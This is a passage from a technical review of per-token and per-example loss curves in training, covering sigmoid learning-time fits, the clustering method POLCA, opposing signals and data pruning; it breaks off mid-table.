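To look for such patterns in language, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. They plotted each token's loss against model size, not training time. The loss dropped at one size for some tokens, but at several sizes for most. If the theory is right, most tokens are therefore polygenic.

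That condition is hard to test. The theory can explain a sudden drop as one quantum and a gradual decline as many, so it can fit almost any falling curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is learned in discrete units, and they accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also used only one model of each size, so some of the sudden drops may be noise.

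"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tries to find quanta, the discrete skills it proposes that models learn, directly by grouping tokens whose losses have similar gradients, on the assumption that such tokens rely on the same parts of the network. The paper applies this method to 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted almost perfectly. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing numerical sequences. The scaling law for model size, with an exponent of 0.083, implies that group sizes should fall with rank as a power law with exponent -1.08. The measured exponent was -1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

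This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because α is the size of the exponent minus 1. The groups therefore imply an α of 0.24, almost three times the measured value, with an uncertainty range of about 0.04 to 0.44. Liu and colleagues add that quanta found this way often don't correspond to skills people can interpret.

### One sigmoid per token

Wang and colleagues avoid having to identify skills. They fit a single S-shaped step, a sigmoid, to the loss of each token and study when the steps happen. For token *i* at training step *t*, the fitted curve is

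$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))\big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The learning time $\tau_i$ is the middle of the drop, $\Delta_i$ is its size and $\lambda_i$ is its sharpness. The loss starts near $\ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i$ and ends near $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. The middle 80% of the drop takes about $4.4/\lambda_i$ steps. $\Delta_i$ is negative for a token whose loss rises.

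The rate at which this curve falls is a pulse, which is close to zero except around the learning time:

$$-\frac{d\ell_i}{dt} \approx \frac{\Delta_i\lambda_i}{4}\,\operatorname{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)}{2}\right)$$

The rate at which token $i$'s loss falls is a pulse with area $\Delta_i$. The average loss falls at the average of these rates, so at any moment it falls mainly because of the tokens the model is learning at that moment.

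Wang and colleagues then simplify. They shift every pulse so that its centre is at zero and average them to get one shared pulse, $g$. If $p(\tau)$ is the distribution of learning times, the average loss falls at approximately the rate

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

This operation, called a convolution, places a copy of the shared pulse at every learning time and adds the copies. This blurs the distribution of learning times by the width of the pulse. If the pulse is narrow, the blurring has little effect, and the loss falls fastest when the model is learning the most tokens.

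### From learning times to a power law

In the simplest case, every token's loss drops by the same amount Δ, and each drop is instantaneous. Suppose that the first tokens drop at step $t_0$ and that from then on the density of learning times is $a\,t_0^a\,t^{-(1+a)}$. The remaining loss is Δ times the share of tokens that the model hasn't learned yet:

$$L(t)-E = \Delta\int_t^\infty a\,t_0^{a}\,s^{-(1+a)}\,ds = \Delta\left(\frac{t_0}{t}\right)^{a}$$

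The density has exponent 1 + *a*, and the remaining loss has exponent *a*. With *a* = 0.5 and $t_0$ = 1,000, the loss falls as follows.

| Training step | Tokens not yet learned | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | Δ |
| 4,000 | 50% | 0.5Δ |
| 16,000 | 25% | 0.25Δ |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 0.125Δ |

Each halving takes four times as many steps. In general it takes $2^{1/a}$ times as many, which is 32 times for *a* = 0.2. With a million tokens, each drop lowers the average by a millionth of Δ, so the average curve looks smooth even though each token's loss falls in a single jump.

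The quantization model is a special case with *a* = α/(α+1). Wang and colleagues give a similar reason why language might produce such a distribution. Complicated patterns far outnumber simple ones, but each complicated pattern is rare and takes a long time to learn.

### Three sets of training runs

Wang and colleagues tested the reconstruction on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. Their main models are mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

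| What varies | Models | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model with 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models, from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens each |

In the second and third sets, "learning time" means the amount of data, or the computation per token, at which a token's loss drops. Wang and colleagues tuned the training settings and used the best results at each scale, so neighbouring points on a token's curve come from different runs. Some jumps may therefore reflect differences between runs.

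In all three sets, the distribution of learning times was close to a power law, and the reconstructed rate of fall closely matched the real one in the plots. Wang and colleagues measure the fit only for a much smaller model, with 19 million parameters and 3 billion training tokens. For four combinations of training data and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the reconstruction explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate of fall. These figures are less impressive than they seem because the loss falls far faster at the beginning than later. A reconstruction can score well by matching the early part, even if it does badly on the long tail that makes the curve a power law.

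The learning times look reasonable. On average, the model learned tokens in books, academic papers and general web pages earliest and tokens in code latest. It also learned rare tokens and tokens that need a long context later than others. The result for rare tokens agrees with the frequency effect that Chang and colleagues found.

The appendix adds experiments on arithmetic problems, where the experimenters control the distribution of difficulty. Each problem combines additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23, so there are 23 possible answers. Problem lengths range from 1 to 10. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer for 400,000 steps on problems with all lengths equally common. It learned short problems first and long ones last, and the average loss fell almost linearly rather than as a power law. They then made long problems rarer, with frequencies proportional to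 one over the square of the length. In both cases, the reconstruction matched how fast the loss fell.

The straight line shows that the method doesn't turn every loss curve into a power law, and that the shape of the curve depends on the mix of problems. The second experiment would have been a stronger test if Wang and colleagues had predicted an exponent from the new mix and compared it with the measured one.

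### Why a good reconstruction is weak evidence

The learning times are estimated from the same loss curves that their distribution is used to reconstruct. If a sigmoid fits each token's curve well, the average of the sigmoids has to resemble the average loss, whatever its shape. The reconstruction could fail only when the individual pulses are replaced with a shared one. Since that replacement works, the learning times and one average pulse must contain most of the information about the average loss, but this doesn't explain why the learning times have that distribution.

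*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives step-like learning in a simplified model of networks and points out that such steps can add up to any decreasing curve. So we can't conclude that a network learned in steps just because a set of steps reproduces its average loss.

A power law doesn't even require sudden drops. Suppose that each token's loss decays gradually as $e^{-t/\tau}$, with no plateau at the start, and that τ has the same distribution as before. For *t* much larger than $t_0$, the remaining loss is

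$$\Delta\int_{t_0}^{\infty} a\,t_0^{a}\,\tau^{-(1+a)}\,e^{-t/\tau}\,d\tau \;\approx\; \Gamma(1+a)\,\Delta\left(\frac{t_0}{t}\right)^{a}$$

where Γ is the gamma function. For *a* = 0.5 the constant Γ(1.5) is 0.89, so this curve lies 11% below the one for sudden drops and has exactly the same exponent. The average loss can't distinguish the two cases, because a change in *k* would hide the difference.

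Stronger evidence would come from predicting the learning times without using the loss curves, for example from how often each pattern occurs in the training data. Changing the data and checking whether the curve moves as predicted would also help. Wang and colleagues partly do this by reweighting the training data according to learning times.

### Tokens with several transitions

Evidence for sudden drops has to come from single-token curves. Wang and colleagues show 50 from the large run, five from each of ten periods of training, and most of the drops are easy to see. But they chose examples with a strong signal, so we can learn little from them about how many other tokens behave the same way. The drops that recurred across seeds are unlikely to be noise, but Wang and colleagues compared only a few tokens across seeds.

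Wang and colleagues reject the idea that single tokens follow power laws, but *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* finds that power laws approximate a substantial fraction of single-token curves well in OLMo-2 models trained on different amounts of data. It also describes these curves as varied and often noisy, with "no obvious shared parametric form". Both conclusions could fit the same noisy data. If a token's main drop comes before the first checkpoint, for instance, only the flattening end of the curve is visible, and a power law may fit that well. The two studies agree that the smooth law for the average doesn't simply repeat the shape of every token's curve.

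A single sigmoid can't describe a polygenic token well. Suppose a token's loss falls by 1 at step 2,000 and by 1 again at step 50,000. The sigmoid can follow one drop and miss the other, or it can spread one slow drop over the whole period and put the learning time at a step where the loss isn't changing. These errors may cancel over many tokens, so the average of the fits can be accurate even when many individual learning times are meaningless.

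Rising losses are also a problem, because a token whose loss falls and later rises again still gets only one transition. Mircea and colleagues measured interference as high as 0.95, which means the net drop was only 5% of the total movement in token losses, compared with about half at the start. If all this movement were real learning and forgetting, a single pulse could not represent both. To settle this, we would need to know how much of the movement is noise and what share of the fitted steps go up at each stage of training.

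### Whether late drops resemble early ones

The shared pulse also requires that a drop's size not depend on when it happens. If the size of a drop at time *t* is proportional to $t^{-b}$, the exponent of the remaining loss becomes *a* + *b*, so the learning times alone predict the wrong curve.

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a network that learns to imitate another network whose neurons contribute less and less to the output. The first network learns the *p*-th neuron after a time proportional to $p^\beta$, and the loss falls as $t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$. If β is 1, the network learns neurons at a constant rate, so the loss falls as 1/*t* only because each new neuron lowers it by less than the one before.

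Wang and colleagues check for this most directly on the arithmetic problems, where neither the size nor the sharpness of the transitions changed systematically with learning time. But the task nearly fixes their size, because almost every answer starts as a guess among 23 options, with a loss of 3.1, and ends near zero once the model can solve the problem. In ordinary text, starting and ending losses vary widely from token to token.

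For real text, they sorted the large run's tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found that the average pulses looked alike. They also compared seven kinds of text. Each kind's median drop was within 5% of the overall median, and its median sharpness within 16%. For code, which the model learned last on average, the median drop was about 5% larger than the overall median and the median sharpness about 14% higher. This is fairly good evidence against a large change in drop size, although medians can hide changes among the tokens with the largest drops, which affect the average loss most.

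The average pulse for each kind of text had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the shared pulse. Part of this similarity comes from the method, because every sigmoid has a derivative of the same form, whatever the original curve looked like. Cosine similarity is also unaffected by height, and it is still 0.91 when one such pulse is twice as wide as the other. A score of 0.999 does rule out a twofold difference in average width.

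No one seems to have independently replicated these results yet. Wang and colleagues have published their code and the loss curves of a million tokens, so other researchers could test the central assumption without training a model. They could fit one step, two steps and a power law to each token's loss at some checkpoints and see which best predicts its loss at the others. They could also plot the size of the drops against learning time for the same tokens to see whether the shared pulse holds throughout training.

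## Grouping examples by the shape of their loss curves

Fitting one sigmoid to each token's loss curve reduces the curve to when the loss changes, by how much and how sharply. Clustering uses the whole curve and groups examples whose curves are similar. If the loss on several hundred tokens falls at the same point in training, predicting them may depend on something the model has just learned, and we may be able to identify it from what the tokens have in common. But whether two curves count as similar depends on how the researcher compares them.

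### Choices in comparing curves

Raw loss is the simplest quantity to compare. Kangaslahti and colleagues also list the change in loss between checkpoints, which ignores the starting level, and the absolute value of that change. Researchers can also normalise each curve by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which leaves only its shape.

The distance between two curves *x* and *y* is usually Euclidean, $d=\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-y_t)^2}$. For normalised curves with *n* checkpoints, it equals $\sqrt{2n(1-r)}$, where *r* is their correlation, so the closest curves are those with the highest correlation.

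The table gives the distances between the four examples in the invented matrix. Its last row shows the two-group split in which the curves are closest to their group's average.

| Pair | Raw loss | Change in loss | Normalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.08 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| A and C | 1.59 | 1.37 | 3.22 |
| B and C | 1.39 | 1.52 | 3.42 |
| A and D | 4.81 | 1.38 | 4.26 |
| B and D | 4.14 | 1.40 | 4.02 |
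| C and D | 3.52 | 1.64 | 3.48 |
| Best two groups | A, B, C / D | A, B, D / C | A, B / C, D |

Grouping by raw loss separates D from the others because its loss is always high. Grouping by the change in loss narrowly separates C, whose loss jumps up and down. Normalising the curves groups A with B, because both fall steadily, and C with D, because neither fits with A and B. C and D don't resemble each other (their correlation is about zero).

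Raw loss is a reasonable choice for finding mislabelled examples, because their loss tends to be high. Changes in loss or normalised curves are better for finding examples that a network learns together. However, normalising stretches a curve that wobbles between 0.010 and 0.012 to the same height as one that falls from 3 to 0, so noise can look like learning.

The groups also depend on whether the method may shift curves in time. B's last four values are A's first four, so shifting B by two checkpoints makes the distance between those stretches zero. When Wang and colleagues aligned the pulses from their arithmetic problems in this way, a single shape accounted for 86.3% of the summed squares, though fitting sigmoids makes pulses look alike. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't shift the curves, because they want to find examples whose losses change at the same time.

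The clustering method also affects how the curves are grouped. K-means starts with a preset number of provisional centres, one for each group. It assigns every curve to the nearest centre, replaces each centre with the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Even a curve that resembles no others is assigned to a group, which is why C ends up with D.

HDBSCAN, a density-based method, looks for regions where many curves lie close together. It links curves whose distance from one another is below a limit, then gradually lowers the limit so large groups split into smaller ones. It keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of limits and marks the remaining curves as outliers. The researcher sets a minimum group size rather than the number of groups, so the method can't find patterns that occur in fewer examples than that minimum.

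### Comparison with examples of a known type

A nearest-neighbour method needs some examples whose type is already known. In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) construct such examples, which they call probes, using 250 training images for each type. The "typical" and "atypical" probes are the images with the highest and lowest consistency scores. The researchers make other types by giving images random labels, adding noise to the pixels, or replacing the whole image with noise and giving it a random label.

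The network trains on the probes along with everything else, because leaving them out could make their curves drift away from those of the training examples. The method records each example's loss after every epoch and finds the 20 probes with the nearest raw loss curves. The estimated probability that example *i*, with curve $s_i$, is of type *m* is the share of those neighbours that belong to type *m*:

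$$p(m\mid s_i) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{nearest }20}\mathbf{1}[m_j = m]$$

If 14 of the neighbours have random labels and six are atypical, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with another 250 images of each type. On the four types with the most distinct curves, it classified about 81.9% of the images correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding two more types, images with random labels and images unlike the rest of the dataset, lowered accuracy to about 78% because their curves overlap. If accuracy on the first four types stayed the same, it was only about 70% on the two new ones, which matters because wrong labels are among the main things people want to find.

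The method can also correct labels during training. It replaces the label *y* with a mixture of *y* and the network's own prediction $\hat y$:

$$\bar y = p(\text{clean})\,y + p(\text{noisy})\,\hat y$$

With very high label noise, this gave about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 16.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 47% and 6.5% for a method that Arazo and colleagues designed for the purpose. It also worked nearly as well when correction started after 10 epochs instead of 105. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a yes-or-no decision, the results were much worse, which suggests that many curves lie between the clean and noisy probes.

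They also used the method to find examples from minority groups in two datasets with misleading patterns. It did as well as or better than JTT, which picks out examples that a network hasn't fitted early in training. But this test used the entire validation set, with its group labels, as probes, so the method needed far more labelled data than in the other experiments.

Typical and atypical probes predictably have different curves, because the consistency scores used to choose them closely track learning speed. The random labels are also easier to recognise than many real mistakes, because people tend to confuse similar classes. And the method has to assign every example to one of the probe types, even if none of them fits.

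### Splitting the loss by direction

If a model learns two skills at the same time, clustering by loss puts the tokens that need either skill in the same cluster. A polygenic token, which needs several skills, can join only one cluster even if it shares a drop in loss with several other clusters. Kangaslahti and colleagues address both problems with Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), which splits each token's loss into parts before clustering.

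Each part belongs to one direction in which the parameters can move. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to all the parameters, written as a vector *b* of length 1. They choose directions using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. They expect such directions to correspond to boundaries between the model's possible decisions.

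The method takes the most sharply curved direction at the first checkpoint. At each later checkpoint, it adds the most sharply curved direction among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. The full Hessian of a model with 9 million parameters has about 90 trillion entries, but the method needs only the Hessian's products with vectors, so it doesn't have to store the full matrix.

The next step estimates how much movement along each direction changes the loss on each token. Let $\delta_b = \langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$ be the distance the parameters move along *b* between two checkpoints. The change in the loss of token *x* due to this movement is approximately

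$$\text{POLCA}(x,b;\theta_t) = \langle b,\nabla\ell(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\delta_b + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_t(x,b)\,\delta_b^2$$

The first term is the slope of the token's loss along *b* multiplied by the distance. The second corrects for the curvature of that token's loss, $\lambda_t(x,b)$. Calculating this curvature separately for every token would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the curvature for the whole dataset by a ratio: the change in the token's slope between the two checkpoints over the change in the dataset's slope.

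Adding up these changes gives the projected loss, which starts at zero:

$$L_b(x,\theta_t)=\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\text{POLCA}(x,b;\theta_i)$$

A token's exact loss is its ordinary loss. Suppose the parameters move 0.1 along one direction, where the slope of the token's loss is -2, and 0.15 along another, where the slope is 1. If we ignore curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.15. The exact loss falls by only 0.05, so its curve barely shows either change.

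Kangaslahti and colleagues discard directions along which the average projected loss rises, because these directions probably reflect oscillation. For each direction they keep, they also remove the tokens whose own projected loss rises. They then cluster the remaining tokens with HDBSCAN separately for each direction, so a token can belong to a different cluster in each.

POLCA builds on Loss Change Allocation (LCA), a method by Lan and colleagues that attributes changes in the whole dataset's loss to individual parameters. LCA uses only the slope term, and this seems to be enough for POLCA too, since leaving out the curvature term hardly changes the clusters. (The appendix gives a cosine similarity of 0.00055 and a distance of 0.99987 between the two versions, which would make them almost unrelated. The two numbers have probably been swapped.)

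### Finding carries in addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a 3-layer, 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the tens digit receives a carry from 7 + 6 and the thousands digit receives one from 9 + 5, but the hundreds digit receives none. The validation set had 1,250 sums with four output digits each, or 5,000 tokens. The team recorded the losses every 20 steps and added a direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50 directions.

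Clustering by exact loss produced two clusters, which largely separated the digits by position but not by whether they received a carry. With POLCA, the first direction separated the thousands digits, and the second gave a cluster in which 90% of the tokens received a carry.

To compare methods, they calculated the homogeneity of each cluster, which is the share of its tokens that receive a carry. They counted only clusters in which more than 85% of the carries went to tens or hundreds digits, because the thousands digit is too easy. It is 1 if there is a carry and 0 if there isn't. Recall is the share of all carry tokens that the cluster contains, and F1 combines recall and homogeneity.

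| Curves used for clustering | Highest homogeneity | Recall of that cluster | F1 of that cluster | Share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0.617 | 0 |
| Change in exact loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0.678 | 0 |
| Squared slope along each direction | 0.664 | 0.947 | 0.781 | 0.284 |
| LCA | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.019 |
| POLCA, slope term only | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.848 | 0.307 |
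| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.838 | 0.355 |

If the digits are random, 45% of the tens digits and 49.5% of the hundreds digits receive a carry. The exact-loss clusters therefore contain about as many carries as we would expect by chance, while POLCA's best cluster consists almost entirely of carries.

### Where the high homogeneity comes from

POLCA achieves higher homogeneity than LCA but misses more carries, so its F1 score is only slightly higher. The recall figures exclude tokens that HDBSCAN marked as outliers, so the cluster may contain a smaller share of all carries than 0.736.

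LCA was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because Kangaslahti and colleagues applied it only to the 50 parameters with the largest values at the end of training. Each of POLCA's 50 directions combines all 9 million parameters, so it can reflect a skill spread across the network.

Choosing the highest homogeneity also favours methods that produce more clusters. Exact loss produced two, while each of the POLCA directions that Kangaslahti and colleagues plot produced three, so 50 directions could produce about 150. The number of clusters can't explain the result on its own. If the 150 clusters were random samples of 150 tokens each (the minimum size), drawn from data in which half the tokens were carries, the best cluster would have a homogeneity of only about 0.61. But real clusters aren't random samples, and using more directions makes it more likely that one happens to separate the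 carries.

Removing tokens whose projected loss rises may matter more. This step removed an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens for each direction. Suppose movement along some direction lowers the loss on digits with a carry and raises it on digits without one. Removing the tokens with rising loss then leaves mostly carries, so any cluster of the remaining tokens will look homogeneous, whatever the shape of their curves. The direction would still distinguish carries, but the clustering would add nothing. Reporting the share of carries among the remaining tokens before clustering would show how much the clustering contributes.

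The test with random directions makes this a serious possibility. Kangaslahti and colleagues replaced the Hessian directions with 50 random orthogonal ones and still found a cluster with a homogeneity of 0.902, higher than the 0.856 they got by computing the Hessian directions from checkpoints in shuffled order. Recall was lower with random directions (0.655), but the result shows that high homogeneity doesn't require directions of high curvature.

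They also chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task, so a task with different skills would be a fairer test.

### What counts as a hidden breakthrough

The share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs depends much more on the choice of directions. It was 0.031 for random directions, 0.304 for the shuffled Hessian and 0.355 for POLCA. A hidden breakthrough is one that happens after the average exact loss has levelled off, which here means after step 1,000. To find the time of a breakthrough in a curve *f*, Kangaslahti and colleagues use

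$$\text{break}(f,x,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\;\big[f(x,t+\Delta)-f(x,t)\big]-\big[f(x,t)-f(x,t-\Delta)\big]$$

with Δ = 100 steps. They average the times over all the tokens in a cluster and count the breakthrough as hidden if the average is later than step 1,000.

They describe the result as the start of the breakthrough. That is correct for accuracy, which rises, but not for loss. Suppose the loss stays at 3 until step 900, falls steadily to 1 by step 1,100 and stays there. The expression is -1 at step 900, 0 at step 1,000 and 1 at step 1,100, so the formula returns step 1,100, where the drop ends. The breakthrough then counts as hidden even though it started before the cut-off. The code may use the opposite sign, but the formula as printed dates breakthroughs too late and so counts more of them as hidden.

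The formula also returns a time for every curve, even one with no breakthrough. If a curve contains only noise, the time could fall anywhere in the 10,000 steps of training, and would average around step 5,000. A few such curves can shift the average for a whole cluster. If 170 tokens have a breakthrough at step 500 and 30 noisy ones average step 5,000, the cluster's average is step 1,175, so the cluster counts as having a "hidden breakthrough" that most of its tokens don't share.

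The zero for exact loss is also a weak comparison. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the cut-off because the exact loss levels off there, and with two clusters the share could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The low figure for random directions is better evidence, since noise alone should affect those curves too. But we would also expect the most oscillation in directions of high curvature, and a late swing in the loss can give a late time without lasting improvement. A stricter definition would require the projected loss to fall by a minimum amount and stay low.

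### Grammatical clusters in English

For natural language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 3-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps, or about 115 million tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and tracked the loss on 12,600 validation tokens. They report 30 directions, one every 750 steps, although 14,000 steps at that spacing would give only about 19. They removed tokens whose projected loss rose, an average of 6,656 per direction.

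Many of the clusters correspond to simple grammatical or typographic patterns, such as repeated line breaks, commas after a parenthetical phrase, or the word "of". In several clusters, the projected loss changes suddenly while the exact loss looks smooth. Clustering by exact loss gave only two groups, one of filler tokens that pad short texts and one of tokens that continue a noun.

The researchers labelled the clusters partly by hand. A program first tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. For each of these four positions, it found the smallest set of tags that covered 70% of the cluster, and kept that set as a label if it contained no more than two tags. The researchers discarded four directions whose average projected loss rose. Of the remaining 26, 22 had at least one cluster with such a label. The researchers then wrote the final labels after looking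 at the most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest the cluster's medoid, its most central member.

These labels are useful descriptions but weak evidence that each cluster corresponds to one skill. The ten examples are the most typical members of a cluster, and they make up at most about 3% of it, since each cluster has at least 300 tokens. One cluster is labelled as "from" and "the" after the first clause of a sentence, but the main text describes it as "to" and "from". Common patterns such as line breaks might also dominate a group formed in some other way. Applying the same labelling procedure to clusters formed from random directions would show how often simple labels arise by chance.

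The minimum cluster size also limits what the method can find. After the removals, about 5,900 tokens remain for a typical direction, so a pattern has to account for about 5% of them to form a cluster. A fact about a particular city is too rare for that. The labels also favour grammar, because they are parts of speech and can't describe a pattern of meaning. Kangaslahti and colleagues say the clusters without simple labels probably include other interpretable skills.

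None of these tests shows that a direction causes the model to learn a skill. Researchers could test this by undoing a trained model's movement along one direction. If moving along that direction taught the model to carry digits, the model should then make more mistakes on sums with carries and hardly any more on other sums.

### One drop or several

Wang and colleagues describe the loss on a typical token as falling in one main step, while Kangaslahti and colleagues look for several breakthroughs behind the same curve. The two accounts are partly compatible. Wang and colleagues fit a sigmoid to the exact loss and say it is meant to capture only the dominant drop. A single visible step in a token's exact loss could combine movements along several directions.

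Two drops can also look like one if they are close together. If each is a sigmoid with the same height and sharpness λ, the rate at which their sum falls has a single peak when their centres are less than about 2.6/λ steps apart. This is about 60% of the 4.4/λ steps taken by the middle 80% of one drop. A single sigmoid will then fit the sum quite well, even though the model learned two things.

The accounts conflict when the drops are far apart. Wang and colleagues explain why learning times follow a power law by assuming that the last pattern needed to predict a token determines its learning time. But their fit tends to place the learning time at the largest drop, which may come earlier.

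The experiments also differ in scale. The model in Wang and colleagues' main run was about 37 times as large as Kangaslahti and colleagues' English model and was trained on about 2,600 times as much text. Large models may learn differently, or they may also have breakthroughs along single directions. The million loss curves that Wang and colleagues published aren't enough to tell, because POLCA also requires gradients and saved parameters. Kangaslahti and colleagues identify the computation needed for the Hessian and the need for frequent checkpoints as the main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models.

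It would be easier to fit one and two sigmoids to the exact losses in the addition task, where the skills are known. If POLCA's account of carries is right, the loss curves for digits that receive a carry should need a second sigmoid more often than the curves for digits that don't, unless the two skills develop at nearly the same time.

### Groups that move in opposite directions

Some of the English clusters have loss curves that mirror each other. Along one direction, the projected loss on noun phrases that rename something (as in "Paris, the capital") falls when the projected loss on other phrases after a comma rises, and vice versa. The falls are generally larger than the rises, so the projected loss decreases overall for both groups.

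In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024) offer an explanation for such movements. They found that training data contain pairs of unusual groups of examples that share a strong feature but need opposite responses to it. For example, photographs of aeroplanes and of flying birds may both contain a lot of blue sky. If the network starts to treat sky as stronger evidence for "aeroplane", the loss falls on the aeroplanes and rises on the birds.

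In a simplified version with equally large groups, let *s* be the strength of the feature and *w* the weight that the network gives it as evidence for "aeroplane". The average loss is

$$L(w)=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-sw}\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\big(1+e^{sw}\big)$$

The first term comes from the aeroplanes and the second from the birds. The best compromise is *w* = 0, but gradient descent can overshoot it. With *s* = 8, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0.1, one step has this effect:

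| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight *w* | 0.10 | -0.05 |
| Loss on aeroplanes | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Loss on birds | 1.17 | 0.51 |
| Average loss | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The average loss hardly changes, while the loss on each group changes by more than 0.5. The next step moves the weight back above zero and reverses both changes. The swings die out here, but the curvature of the loss at *w* = 0 is $s^2/4$, so it grows quickly as the network amplifies the feature. Once the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step near *w* = 0 overshoots by more than the last.

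Rosenfeld and Risteski argue that the two opposing groups of examples help cause two known patterns in training. In the first, progressive sharpening, the greatest curvature of the loss increases as training continues. In the second, the edge of stability, this curvature is near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and training often ends up in this state. They prove that the behaviour occurs in a two-layer linear network under a simple model of the data. They also plot the oscillating class probabilities of one image at four consecutive training steps.

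Opposing signals would also explain why POLCA finds groups that move in opposite directions, since it chooses directions of high curvature, where these signals produce the largest swings. But POLCA also removes tokens whose projected loss rises overall, so if one group in an opposing pair improves overall while the other gets worse, it discards the group that gets worse. Researchers interested in opposing groups should keep the tokens whose loss rises, or cluster by the size of each change and ignore its sign, so that simultaneous rises and falls count as similar.

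The mirrored clusters may still have another cause. In the simplified example the weight changes sign at every step, but Kangaslahti and colleagues recorded the English losses only every 200 steps. If a swing reverses at every step, measurements taken an even number of steps apart always fall on the same side of it, so the slower movements in their curves may reflect a lasting change in what the model predicts after a comma. Recording the losses at several consecutive steps around each checkpoint would help to distinguish such a change from a step-by-step oscillation.

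## Choosing training data by its learning curves

If a score measures how much an example contributes to training, removing the lowest-scoring examples should do little harm, and less than removing the same number at random. Choosing training data is therefore a practical test of the scores and clusters described above. It also saves computation if collecting the learning curves takes less computation than training on fewer examples saves.

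### Removing the easiest images

Toneva and colleagues removed CIFAR-10 images in order of forgetting count, starting with the unforgettable ones, and retrained a network from scratch on the rest with the same settings. Accuracy barely changed when they removed 30% of the images and fell by less than 0.2% when they removed 35%, but it dropped quickly when they removed images at random.

Forgetting counts identify images that the network can do without, but not every unforgettable image is unnecessary. On permuted MNIST, 75.3% of the images were unforgettable, yet accuracy held up only until about 50% of the images were removed. An image may be easy because the network learns the same pattern from many similar images, which it can't do once those are removed too.

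In another test, Toneva and colleagues removed one block of 5,000 images at a time and kept the other 45,000. Removing blocks with higher forgetting counts mostly hurt performance more. The trend reversed for the blocks with the highest counts, which suggests that some of the most forgotten images do more harm than good, perhaps because their labels are wrong.

Paul and colleagues removed more of CIFAR-10 using EL2N, the average size of the error early in training. They could discard the lowest-scoring half of the images without losing accuracy, with scores from epoch 20 averaged over ten networks. On CIFAR-100 they discarded 25%, and they report no loss of accuracy in one place in the paper and a 1% drop in another.

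They also looked for the best 40% of CIFAR-10 to keep. They sorted the images by score, then moved a window covering 40% of the list from the easy end toward the hard end, training on the images inside it at each position. Accuracy rose until the window reached the highest scores, and the best window left out about 500 of the hardest images. When they randomised 10% of the labels, the best window left out more of the hardest images. The high-scoring images therefore include both useful hard images and harmful ones, and finding the right cut-off requires a validation set with reliable labels.

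Accuracy dropped sharply at extreme levels of pruning (removing data before training). Paul and colleagues suspect that the remaining images, those with the highest scores, miss whole groups of ordinary images that appear in the test set.

Near-duplicates cause a related problem. Each of two matching images has a low leave-one-out score, so pruning by that score can remove both and leave no similar images in the training set. Such mistakes become more likely as the share of removed data grows.

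### Why the rule reverses when data are scarce

Keeping the hardest examples works only when data is plentiful. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, explain why with a perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Each input *x* is a list of *N* random numbers, and its label is $y=\text{sign}(T\cdot x)$, where *T* is a fixed direction that the perceptron has to learn. If *T* has length 1, the margin $y\,(T\cdot x)$ is the example's distance from the true boundary, which is small for hard examples.

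An even simpler learner shows why easy examples are better when data are scarce. Suppose it estimates *T* by averaging $y\,x$ over the *n* examples it keeps. The part of this average that points along *T* equals the mean margin $\bar m$. The rest is noise at right angles to *T*, with a length of about $\sqrt{N/n}$. The angle θ between the estimate and *T* is then given by

$$\tan\theta \approx \frac{\sqrt{N/n}}{\bar m}$$

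and the test error is θ/180°. If there are 2*N* examples and the learner keeps half of them, the results are as follows.

| Examples kept | Mean margin | Angle from *T* | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
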